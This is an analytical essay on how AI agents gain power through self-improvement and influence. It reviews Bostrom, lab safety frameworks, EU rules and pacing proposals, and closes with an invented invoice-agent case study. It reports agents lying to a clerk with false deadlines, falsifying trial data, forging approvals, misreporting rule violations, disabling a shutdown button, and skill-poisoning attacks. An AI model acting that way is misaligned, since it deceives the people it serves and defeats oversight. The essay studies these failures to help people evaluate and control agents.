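To win a contest, an agent has to be better than its rivals, so improving may not be enough. *Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom's 2014 book applies this idea to six "superpowers" that might help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

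Suppose an agent can find 30 security flaws a month in a company's software, and the company's engineers can find and repair 40. If better tools let the agent find 60 and the engineers repair 80, the agent has doubled its ability but is no closer to breaking in. If only the agent gets the tools, up to 20 flaws a month may stay open. A test of the agent alone would give the same result in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know who else has the tools. A tool that the agent publishes is usually less worrying than one it keeps private.

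An agent can also gain a relative advantage without improving, for example by persuading the company to cancel its engineers' training. No test of the agent's skills will detect this, because the advantage comes from influence rather than self-improvement.

Bostrom's standard suits the question of whether an AI system could take over the world, but it is much too high for most of what a reviewer has to judge. For example, an agent that wants malicious code approved needs to get past only one maintainer. How much ability an agent needs depends heavily on the opposition it faces. Bostrom also considers a patient, internally coordinated system with no opponents. The threshold for such a system to eventually take over much of the accessible universe appears to be low, and human intelligence would already be enough.

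### How one kind of gain becomes the other

Bostrom's superpowers can also produce one another, so an agent that starts by improving itself may end up with influence, or vice versa. Each step from one superpower to another needs its own evidence.

An agent can use a skill to persuade, as the AI did when it beat the elite debaters by writing fast. But the modest effect of scale suggests that a gain in general ability may add little to an agent's persuasiveness. To show that a new skill made an agent more persuasive, an evaluator could run a randomised experiment comparing versions of the agent with and without the skill. A rise in the agent's test scores and sales in the same month isn't enough evidence, because customers may have had other reasons to buy.

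A skill can also bring in money, which can pay for other people's work. Bales notes that a wealthy AI system could direct human labour by hiring people. A reviewer would want payment records and an estimate of what the agent would have earned without the skill. It also matters who controls the money, because if all the income goes to the owner and the agent has no say in how to spend it, the skill hasn't given the agent any means of hiring anyone.

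Influence over people can also lead to self-improvement. Suppose an agent earns $500 a week by repairing spreadsheets, and its owner lets it spend some of this. It pays an accountant $300 to explain a tax form and stores the explanation. It can now take on tax work, which raises its earnings to $650 a week. Paying the accountant was influence, and storing the explanation was self-improvement. The extra $150 a week would pay for another lesson every two weeks.

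A reviewer who saw only the explanation would record self-improvement, and one who saw only the invoice would record influence. To test whether the two are connected, the reviewer could check that the explanation came from the accountant, then give the agent similar forms with and without the explanation, blocking contact with the accountant both times. If the agent can complete the forms only by asking again, it has access to help but hasn't learned to do the work. If it can complete them alone, it will keep the gain after its contact with the accountant ends. Likewise, an agent that used a skill to get a permission still has the permission after the skill is deleted.

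Nobody in this example has to lose, since the accountant got paid and the customers got their spreadsheets. But somebody does lose if the agent got the $300 by overcharging customers, or if the accountant used to check the forms and the agent now files them unchecked. A chain can begin with a fair payment and end with an agent that nobody can correct, so the reviewer has to look for a loss at each step.

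In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worries about an AI system that can only trade shares. If it gained a large part of the world's wealth, its owners could use the money to develop more general AI. Another replies that the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. That may be too confident, but an agent that turns skill into money and money into labour is vulnerable because it needs other people to keep trading with it at every step, and they can stop if they notice in time.

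### Measuring what people can still do

The approaches so far mostly start with the agent's gain and then look for someone's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring people's power directly and designing AI systems to increase it. Their measure for one person is

W = log₂ of the sum of V(g)² over all possible goals g

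V(g) is the chance that the person would reach goal g if they wanted to, given what they know, how well they make decisions and how everyone else behaves, including the AI system. The measure is in bits. Someone who can reliably get either of two things has 1 bit of power, and someone who can reliably get any of four has 2 bits. Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals that a person can count on. (Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1, but they use 2 in their experiment.)

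Suppose a shopper can buy either of two products, and we don't know which she will want. She can be sure of getting either one, so V is 1 for both goals and she has 1 bit. The table shows how three acts by an agent would affect her.

| What the agent does | Shopper's chances of getting the product she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Writes itself a file editor | 1 and 1 | 1 bit |
| Buys all the stock of one product | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
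| Lies, so that she picks the wrong product half the time | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 bit |

The lie reduces what the shopper can achieve more than the purchase does, even though both products are still in the shop. We also don't have to decide whether an act was self-improvement or influence, because the measure counts only what she can still achieve. In this example the editor doesn't reduce that, but it would if the agent used it to change her order.

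When several people are involved, Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to the people with the least power. If two people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing their only bit. An AI system following this rule would have a strong reason not to help one person by removing another's last real choice.

They tested the idea in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated human and the human's goal. The robot didn't know the goal and got no reward for helping the human reach it. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the method can work in a very simple setting with one human, but it is little evidence that the method would work in a workplace where people want conflicting things.

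A system designed this way might still gain more power than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive a similar measure more formally and add that it is debatable whether a robot's power-seeking is a problem if people gain power too. Bostrom's point about relative ability gives one reason to worry even then, because a robot that improves much faster than the people around it may later be able to take back what it gave them.

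The measure is supposed to include people's future power, so it should count that loss in advance, but only if the AI system predicts the loss correctly from its own model of the world and of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to wishful thinking. They also found that the system might mislead people about each other's behaviour if this helped them reach their goals. They call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

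Counting goals also makes it easy to overlook a single important one. Suppose a person can reliably reach any of 1,024 goals, which gives them 10 bits, and one of those goals is to shut the agent down for good. If the agent removes only that option, the person still has about 9.9986 bits. Heitzig and Potham's analysis shows this could happen. Their system would usually let people pause it, but in most of the cases they considered, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Anyone using this measure to judge an agent should therefore check separately that people can still shut the agent down.

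## Where laboratories and lawmakers draw the line

Some AI rules written by companies and lawmakers require a company to take precautions once a model has a specified ability, such as doing an AI researcher's job. Others govern conduct, for example by forbidding a model to manipulate its users. Companies and lawmakers rarely try to measure people's power directly when they write these rules.

Rules about a model's ability require different evidence from rules about its conduct. To find out whether a model can manipulate people, testers try hard to make it do so, and they learn little if it refuses. To find out whether it obeys a rule against manipulation, they put it in a situation where manipulation would help and watch what it does. A rule about ability fails if the tests underestimate the model, while a rule about conduct fails if the model breaks it, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes did in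 Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

### Thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out how each company plans to manage the most severe risks from its models. All three have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. The table paraphrases OpenAI's version from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as still covering AI research.

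| Threshold | What crosses it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
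| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable, and high security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with higher security |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress | Monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, and public risk reports with outside review |

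An agent that writes itself a file editor falls far below all of these thresholds, which concern the kind of improvement Anthropic was tracking when it estimated that Claude led 26% of its research.

In Anthropic's policy, "dramatic acceleration" means that AI makes as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. For example, if more computation and better algorithms would each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

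Anthropic revised this test in July 2026 to cover a case readers had found unclear. If AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady, the threshold is not crossed, because the steady trend may continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Under the revised test, that alone wouldn't cross the threshold, even if the figure were exactly two. The exception is reasonable for a test of runaway progress, but a company whose steady progress depends on AI doing more of the work each year could still find it increasingly hard to manage without that AI.

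The frameworks also differ in how much they constrain a company that crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires a halt at its Critical level. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures of their own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But every company in a race can make this argument. Anthropic responds by recommending stricter measures for the whole industry, ideally enforced by third parties, while admitting that it can't promise to follow them alone.

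### Why companies single out AI research

OpenAI tracks self-improvement because it could create new problems for human control. If research sped up enough, new dangers might appear faster than people could find and deal with them. Anthropic also warns that AI research alone could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly. Anthropic's threshold also covers other fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

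It is still difficult to judge whether a model has crossed a self-improvement threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for leaving "superhuman research scientist" undefined and for judging its own results. According to this critique, outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity abilities, but not its capacity for self-improvement.

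A company can partly make up for vague thresholds by acting before it is sure a model has crossed them. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it could take the same approach to self-improvement. More independent testing would also help. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside reviewer to examine a risk report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

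All these tests apply to models or companies, so they can miss changes in a particular agent. For example, Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused less often after it learned from its own bug fixes. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a customer's agent could rewrite its notes many times between reports.

### The disagreement over persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as well as weapons, hacking and autonomy. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that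 persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions from society. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies, which forbid political manipulation, and by investigating influence operations.

The last of the five criteria fits influence poorly, because influence can build up gradually. A manager who stops reading an agent's purchase orders suffers no sudden harm and could start reading them again tomorrow, but may never do it. OpenAI could reply that no test of a single model before release would detect this either. The tiny effect of hidden persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues also somewhat supports OpenAI's position, but it offers little reassurance about an agent that only has to get past one maintainer.

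Google DeepMind (2025) moved the other way in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. To test for this, the company randomly assigns people to talk to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model not told to, or neither, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. The tests show both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory.

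The definition is about misuse, so it fits a person who uses a model to deceive voters better than an agent that invents fake identities on its own initiative, as one did in the AISI incident. Google DeepMind covers misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, in the same part of the framework as AI research. Its rules for AI research also cover more of the company's internal use. Since September 2025, it has reviewed the case for safety before large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities, as well as before public release, because a model can help build its successor before any customer sees it. A model can also mislead the company's staff before release, which is a reason to test for manipulation early too.

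Anthropic has no separate threshold for persuasion. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The fourth covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained or the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. In dealing with influence, the policy therefore focuses mainly on the people and processes that are supposed to control a model, and leaves ordinary persuasion to other policies. That is probably the right priority for a policy about catastrophe, though its firm commitments at this threshold are modest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company commits to describing its models' capabilities and its own monitoring.

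Anthropic also expects gains in self-improvement and gains in influence to coincide. By the time models can automate AI research, they may be good at deception and may be producing much of the analysis that people use to judge them. The policy therefore recommends that developers treat key evidence as suspect at that point.

Laboratories are less settled on how to treat abilities that help an agent gather resources or escape control. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI put several of them, including self-replication and preventing a shutdown, into new "research" categories for risks it doesn't yet understand well enough to track. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that prompts more testing, after concluding that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't require stronger safeguards.

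### What models may do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are more useful to a reviewer because they cover an agent's choices during a task. Neither forbids an agent to learn or to write tools. The constitution asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and not to influence the training of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people it answers to would prohibit. It also asks Claude to use power with restraint and to be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have. These rules allow the file editor if the job calls for it, but not a secret change by Claude to its own training data.

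The Model Spec reaches a similar result by limiting goals. An OpenAI model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It may not treat avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as an end in itself. This rule wouldn't be enough alone, because an agent might argue that it collected passwords only to achieve an assigned goal. For longer tasks, the Model Spec therefore also calls for an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals an agent may pursue and the side effects it may cause. An agent that fixes a bug and saves a password for later jobs has probably gone beyond that scope, even if it never uses the password.

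Both documents are stricter about some forms of influence than about self-improvement. The constitution tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and a business that builds on Claude can't authorise it to manipulate users against their own interests. The Model Spec allows persuasive political writing for a general audience but not material designed to manipulate particular people or groups. An operator can therefore authorise almost any ordinary self-improvement but not manipulation, because the person being manipulated hasn't agreed to it.

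These rules work only as well as the training behind them. A capability threshold doesn't measure behavior, so it can trigger precautions against a well-behaved model and offers no guidance about a badly behaved one below the threshold. Companies need both rules and thresholds. Even after a model passes its capability tests, a reviewer still has to read what the agent did.

### Manipulation and loss of control in European rules

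The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It contains no similar ban on self-improvement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. For each risk, a developer must decide in advance what level would be unacceptable, evaluate the model, and hold it back or add safeguards if the risk is too high.

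The code defines manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It isn't obvious whether a volunteer who approves changes to a widely used software library counts as a high-stakes decision-maker, but the volunteer probably should, because so many people rely on the library.

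Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-improvement as one possible source of this risk, along with deception, power-seeking and the autonomous development of other AI systems. It therefore treats manipulation and loss of control as equal risks, and self-improvement as a way harm could arise. This fits the example of the agent that escaped its accountant's check by learning tax law.

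### Slowing down self-improvement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

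Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The rule limits what the company may do with the model, not the model's ability to do AI research, so it works only if the company, or someone checking on it, can tell capability research from safety research. Some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could count as either.

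Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, object that the wait would achieve little. When they added it to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might bring.

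The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, they do work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so they lose 30 days. If the new model is only 10% faster, they lose less than six days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day version. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total at most 84 days. Häggström compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car.

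According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He also proposes capability thresholds that would block training or release if safety had not kept pace, so the wait isn't meant to be the only safeguard. Evaluators could also use the wait to find faults in a model before it helps build the next one, but two weeks is not long for that, especially if the model is good at hiding its faults.

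Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown could help whichever company is ahead. This is a good reason not to leave the rules to Amodei, but it is a weaker argument against a law that applies to every leading company and gives outsiders the power to test and block models.

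US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills on advanced AI, including this one. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None of the bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

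A limit on growth needs a measure of growth, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such a measure is hard to write. The company had to clarify in April 2026 that "double the rate of progress" referred to AI's capabilities and not to researchers' productivity, then revised the test again in July. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in a form it can apply. A regulator would face the same problem, and companies would have a financial reason to dispute the numbers. Such a limit would also do little about influence, because extra computation in training has made models only slightly more persuasive.

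### Limits before the fact and liability after it

The most restrictive of these measures apply to self-improvement. OpenAI's halt, Amodei's waiting period and the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act draft would all take effect before anyone had been harmed. Rules about influence more often apply only after a particular act. One reason is that a company can't easily undo a large gain in capability. It can refuse to release a new model, but the weights still exist and someone could steal them. Another is that dangerous influence often looks useful. Few people would want a law against explaining evidence quickly and clearly, though doing so makes a model persuasive.

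The difficulty with this ranking is that a model far below the research thresholds can still exert worrying influence. An agent can invent identities and pressure a maintainer long before it can design its successor. Defenders of the ranking can answer that such incidents have so far done limited harm and that ordinary law can deal with them. The draft SAFE AI Act would strengthen that answer by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

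Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable under existing law when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, because the threat of being sued doesn't by itself give companies the right incentives. Liability works best when there is an obvious victim and someone to sue. The matplotlib case had a victim, Scott Shambaugh, but the agent's operator was anonymous and the agent reportedly ran on models from several companies. If an agent gradually persuades its own operator to stop checking its work, there may be nobody who knows they have a complaint.

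## Judging two agents step by step

Written rules can't settle every case, so someone has to judge what an agent did. In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to prepare suppliers' invoices and send them to a clerk, who approves or refuses each one. The company receives 100 invoices a month and pays 60 of them on time. Ten of the 100 are flawed, meaning the company shouldn't pay them, for example because the goods never arrived. The clerk mistakenly approves 10% of the flawed invoices, or one a month.

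The agent then improves in one of two ways. Version A notices that the clerk returns many invoices because they lack an order number, so it writes itself a better checking tool, which spots the gap and fills in the number from the company's records. Version B notices that the clerk works faster when a payment is due that day. It starts telling the clerk that ordinary invoices are due today, and saves a note to keep doing so. Each version raises the number of invoices paid on time to 80, but the clerk, hurrying for Version B, now approves 40% of the flawed ones. If the company pays every wrongly approved invoice on time, the monthly results are:

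| | Paid on time | Flawed but paid | Sound and paid on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| Version A | 80 | 1 | 79 |
| Version B | 80 | 4 | 76 |

A reviewer can ask seven questions about each version:

1. Did the task need it?
2. Was it allowed?
3. Whose choices changed?
4. Can it be undone?
5. Who can see it?
6. How far can it spread?
7. What could it be turned into?

This order is a practical suggestion, not an established standard. The first questions can often be answered from instructions and logs, and the most speculative one comes last.

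Chen and colleagues list five things that can change when an agent stores an update or puts it to a new use: how long it lasts (persistence), how easily people can see it (observability), what it may direct (authority), where it applies (scope) and how easily people can reverse it (reversibility). The list helps a reviewer answer the questions about permission, undoing, visibility and spread. But it only describes the update, so the reviewer also has to ask whether the task needed it and how it affected other people.

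### Need and permission

Missing order numbers were delaying payments, so the task explains why Version A wrote its tool. The task also explains why Version B wanted faster approvals, but it didn't require Version B to lie, since Version A got the same number of invoices paid on time without lying.

But if no honest method could have raised the number above 60, Version B should have reported that the clerk was the bottleneck and let the company decide whether to hire another. Chen and colleagues recommend judging separately whether a task can be done and whether a particular way of doing it is permitted.

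Agents under pressure to meet a target often fail to make this distinction. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Only 30 were eligible, and another 25 had test results just above the limit. The agent decided without evidence that those 25 results were data entry errors and replaced them with lower numbers.

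Across 40 such scenarios, the 12 models committed serious violations in 0% to 62.8% of runs. Each scenario had one version that demanded the result and another that only described it as desirable. GPT-5.5 committed violations in 7 of 40 runs when the instructions demanded the result and 10 of 40 when they didn't. The difference is too small to mean much, but those 10 runs show that an agent may break rules to reach a target even when nobody has insisted on it.

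To decide whether Version A's tool was allowed, a reviewer would check whether the agent had permission to write tools and read the order records. Version B is harder to judge, because few companies would think to write a rule against inventing deadlines. But the company employs the clerk to refuse flawed invoices, and the manager who asked for faster payments may have no authority to weaken that check. The agent's permission to get invoices approved quickly doesn't extend to deceiving the clerk.

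Agents may break a rule even when it is written down. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for a second signature. The people who could have waived the rule were away, so the right response was to stop and report the problem. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when the software instructed them to finish the task and sent reminders if they stopped. When the user stated the same rule directly, the rates were 4.7% without those instructions and reminders and 8.5% with them.

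In 98.3% of the violations that involved a document and pressure to finish, the rule had already appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. A reviewer should therefore check whether the agent had seen the relevant rule. If it hadn't, the company can add the rule to the agent's instructions. If it had, repeating the rule there may still help, but the agent also needs software that blocks the forbidden action.

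### Whose choices changed

Both versions seem to have changed the clerk's choices, since the clerk now approves more invoices on time. A reviewer can tell them apart by keeping the invoice the same and changing only what the agent adopted. The clerk would treat a complete invoice the same way whether Version A's tool or a person had filled in the order number, but the false deadline changes what the clerk does with an identical invoice.

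The company could test this with 100 invoices that contain known flaws, attaching the deadline message to a random half. At the rates in this case, the clerk would approve about 20 of the 50 invoices with the message and 5 of those without it. By Dahl's formula, the message's effect would be 0.3. Someone would have to stop payment on the test invoices, and it would be fair to tell the clerk beforehand that such tests take place.

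*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separates harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome. By this standard, Version B wrongs the clerk by misrepresenting the facts, even in a month with no flawed invoices. The three extra flawed payments are a further harm, mainly to the company. A reviewer would have to check the messages to find the wrong to the clerk and the payments to find how much money to recover.

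### Undoing it, seeing it and limiting its spread

If the company deletes Version A's tool, the agent goes back to sending incomplete invoices, but the payments already made are still correct. Deleting Version B's note doesn't recover the money from flawed payments. The clerk may also keep hurrying for a while, having learned that most invoices are urgent.

Version B may also have used the note to write a general procedure for getting approvals, which would remain after the note is deleted. Chen and colleagues report a similar effect with SkillJack, an attack that plants misleading records so that an agent turns them into a harmful skill. After researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded. The company should repeat the invoice task after deleting the note and check whether the false deadlines return.

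A monthly report would show 80 invoices paid on time in either case, so both changes are easy to miss. An engineer can open Version A's tool and see what it does. Version B's note might contain only the instruction "mention that payment is due today", and each message to the clerk would look ordinary. To find the lie, a reviewer has to compare the stated deadlines with the suppliers' payment terms. The clerk may not have time to make that comparison.

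An agent's own account may not reveal that it broke a rule. Lee and colleagues had another model classify the final reports from 178 runs. In each run, the agent was under pressure to finish and broke a rule it had followed without that pressure. In 60 of the reports, the agent falsely claimed that it had complied. In another 51, it left out what it had done or described it without calling it a violation. The agent disclosed the violation in only 67, and in most of those it also tried to justify what it had done.

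How far either change can spread depends on where the agent stored it. Version A's tool may be in a private folder or in a library that other agents use. Version B's note would be more dangerous in a shared memory, where agents that deal with other clerks could read and follow it. The practice could then spread without anyone sending those agents a suspicious message, so monitoring the agents' conversations might not reveal how it spread.

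### What it could be turned into

With small changes, Version A's tool could check delivery notes or customs forms. It could also become harmful if it recorded which errors the clerk misses, because someone could use it to design flawed invoices that get through. But that would require new data and a new purpose, and a reviewer could look for both.

Version B would need a smaller change. It has found that a false deadline makes a person check less carefully, and by changing only the name and the request, it might use the same method on an engineer who approves software changes or a manager who grants passwords.

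Part of the danger comes from how the agent stores what it has learned. Chen and colleagues show that an instruction to choose the fastest option, even at a higher cost, can be just a claim on a website, one user's preference in memory, or a rule that governs many later tasks. Similarly, "the clerk works faster when a payment is due today" is a true observation that could help a manager plan the clerk's day, but it becomes harmful when the agent treats it as a reason to invent deadlines.

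One remedy is to store each entry with a label that limits its use. In AuthMem-Bench, a test described by Chen and colleagues, such labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. A label reading "for scheduling only" might keep Version B's observation out of its messages to the clerk, if the software enforced it.

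Given these answers, the company can keep Version A's tool once someone has tested it. The company should stop Version B's messages, remove the note and anything derived from it, tell the clerk what happened, and recheck every invoice the clerk approved after the messages began.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose 500 agents now use Version A's tool and each handles 100 invoices a month. If the tool adds the wrong order number to one invoice in 1,000, a single agent makes this mistake about once every ten months, while 500 agents together make it about 50 times a month. A supplier who works out how to fool the tool can also fool all 500 agents.

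Whether this reverses the verdict depends on who decided to copy the tool. If the company tested it and introduced it gradually, the tool is still acceptable. If Version A installed it on the other agents without permission, the company should stop it, even if every copy works perfectly. The number of copies affects how much there is to repair, not the verdict.

That repair can be difficult. In EVOMAL, another experiment Chen and colleagues describe, researchers planted eight harmful skills in the libraries of coding agents. The agents then imitated those skills when writing new ones. After the researchers removed the originals, agents using the model Qwen3 were still writing and storing harmful imitations in 68% of tasks in the fifth round, while agents using two other models stopped at once. The company would therefore need a list of every agent that received Version A's tool and every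 tool based on it.

Now suppose only one agent has the tool, but the tool can now also send messages and approvals from staff accounts. The verdict reverses because the tool has more authority, even if the agent still gets 80 invoices paid and has never used the new ability. A single agent that can act as the clerk is more worrying than 500 that can look up order numbers. That agent would be much less worrying if the clerk had to confirm each message before it went out.

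If the agent approves an invoice from the clerk's account, the clerk makes no choice, so asking whose choices changed would wrongly suggest that there is no problem. Asking about permission reveals the problem, because the company gave the clerk, not the agent, the power to approve invoices.

Lee and colleagues saw agents try something similar. One had to pay out a research grant that still needed a second signature. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the software rejected the signature. After two reminders to finish, the agent used an emergency route, even though it had noted that the route was meant for payments that a bank had returned. Another agent invented a note saying that the chief financial officer had approved a regulatory filing by email, and the filing went through.

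An unused ability deserves attention because a test may fail to trigger it. In SkillMisevo-Bench, a test that Chen and colleagues also describe, all 21 self-evolving set-ups stored unsafe skills, but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. A tester who looked only for that harm would have missed the unsafe skills in the other six.

Finally, suppose that Version B tells the clerk openly and truthfully that a supplier's discount ends at five o'clock. This is ordinary persuasion, without the concealment that *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) associates with manipulation. The clerk can check the discount and decide whether it justifies handling that supplier's invoice first. If the clerk's approval rate for flawed invoices also returns to 10%, the verdict is reversed and the company can let the agent continue.

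The agent is no longer lying, which changes how we judge its conduct, but the company still has a problem if the clerk approves 40% of the flawed invoices. The clerk makes more mistakes under time pressure, whatever its cause, so the agent should send urgent invoices earlier or the company should have a second person check them. The company should use the clerk's error rate to decide whether the practice can continue, even when the agent is telling the truth.

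A reviewer should also check when the agent received each invoice. An agent that holds invoices back until the last hour can put the clerk under the same pressure without saying anything false.

### Common errors

A reviewer who counts every improvement as power-seeking would flag Version A's tool even when it can only look up order numbers. A sign of this error is that warnings increase with the amount of work rather than the amount of risk. If a company's agents write 1,000 tools a month and 10 of them give an agent access it shouldn't have, flagging every tool produces 99 false alarms for each real problem, and people will soon stop reading the warnings. It would be better to flag tools that add a permission, reach new people or systems, or do something the task doesn't explain.

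Counting every request as manipulation leads to a similar problem. The reviewer flags the true deadline as readily as the false one, and the warnings increase with the number of messages even when the clerk's decisions on the test invoices stay the same. Counting suspicious phrases is also a poor way to estimate an agent's influence, since one false deadline may affect the clerk more than twenty polite reminders. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded.

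The opposite mistake is to judge by the task score alone, which is 80 for both versions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how three models had handled customer-service tasks that a benchmark counted as successes. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of these successes involved some violation, such as breaking a company policy or giving a customer false information. GPT-5 judged most of the cases, and not every violation was as serious as getting round an approval. But the benchmark's score didn't reflect any of them.

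Subtracting points for flawed payments may not stop the score from rewarding deception. Version B pays 17 more sound invoices on time than before and 3 more flawed ones, so the company is worse off if a flawed payment costs it as much as six late ones. But if flawed payments cost the company little, Version B still gets a good score for deceiving the clerk. Cao and colleagues avoid this by disqualifying any success that involves a serious enough violation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes such successes from false claims of success. The company could detect false claims by comparing the agent's reports with its bank records, but those records would confirm that Version B made its 80 payments.

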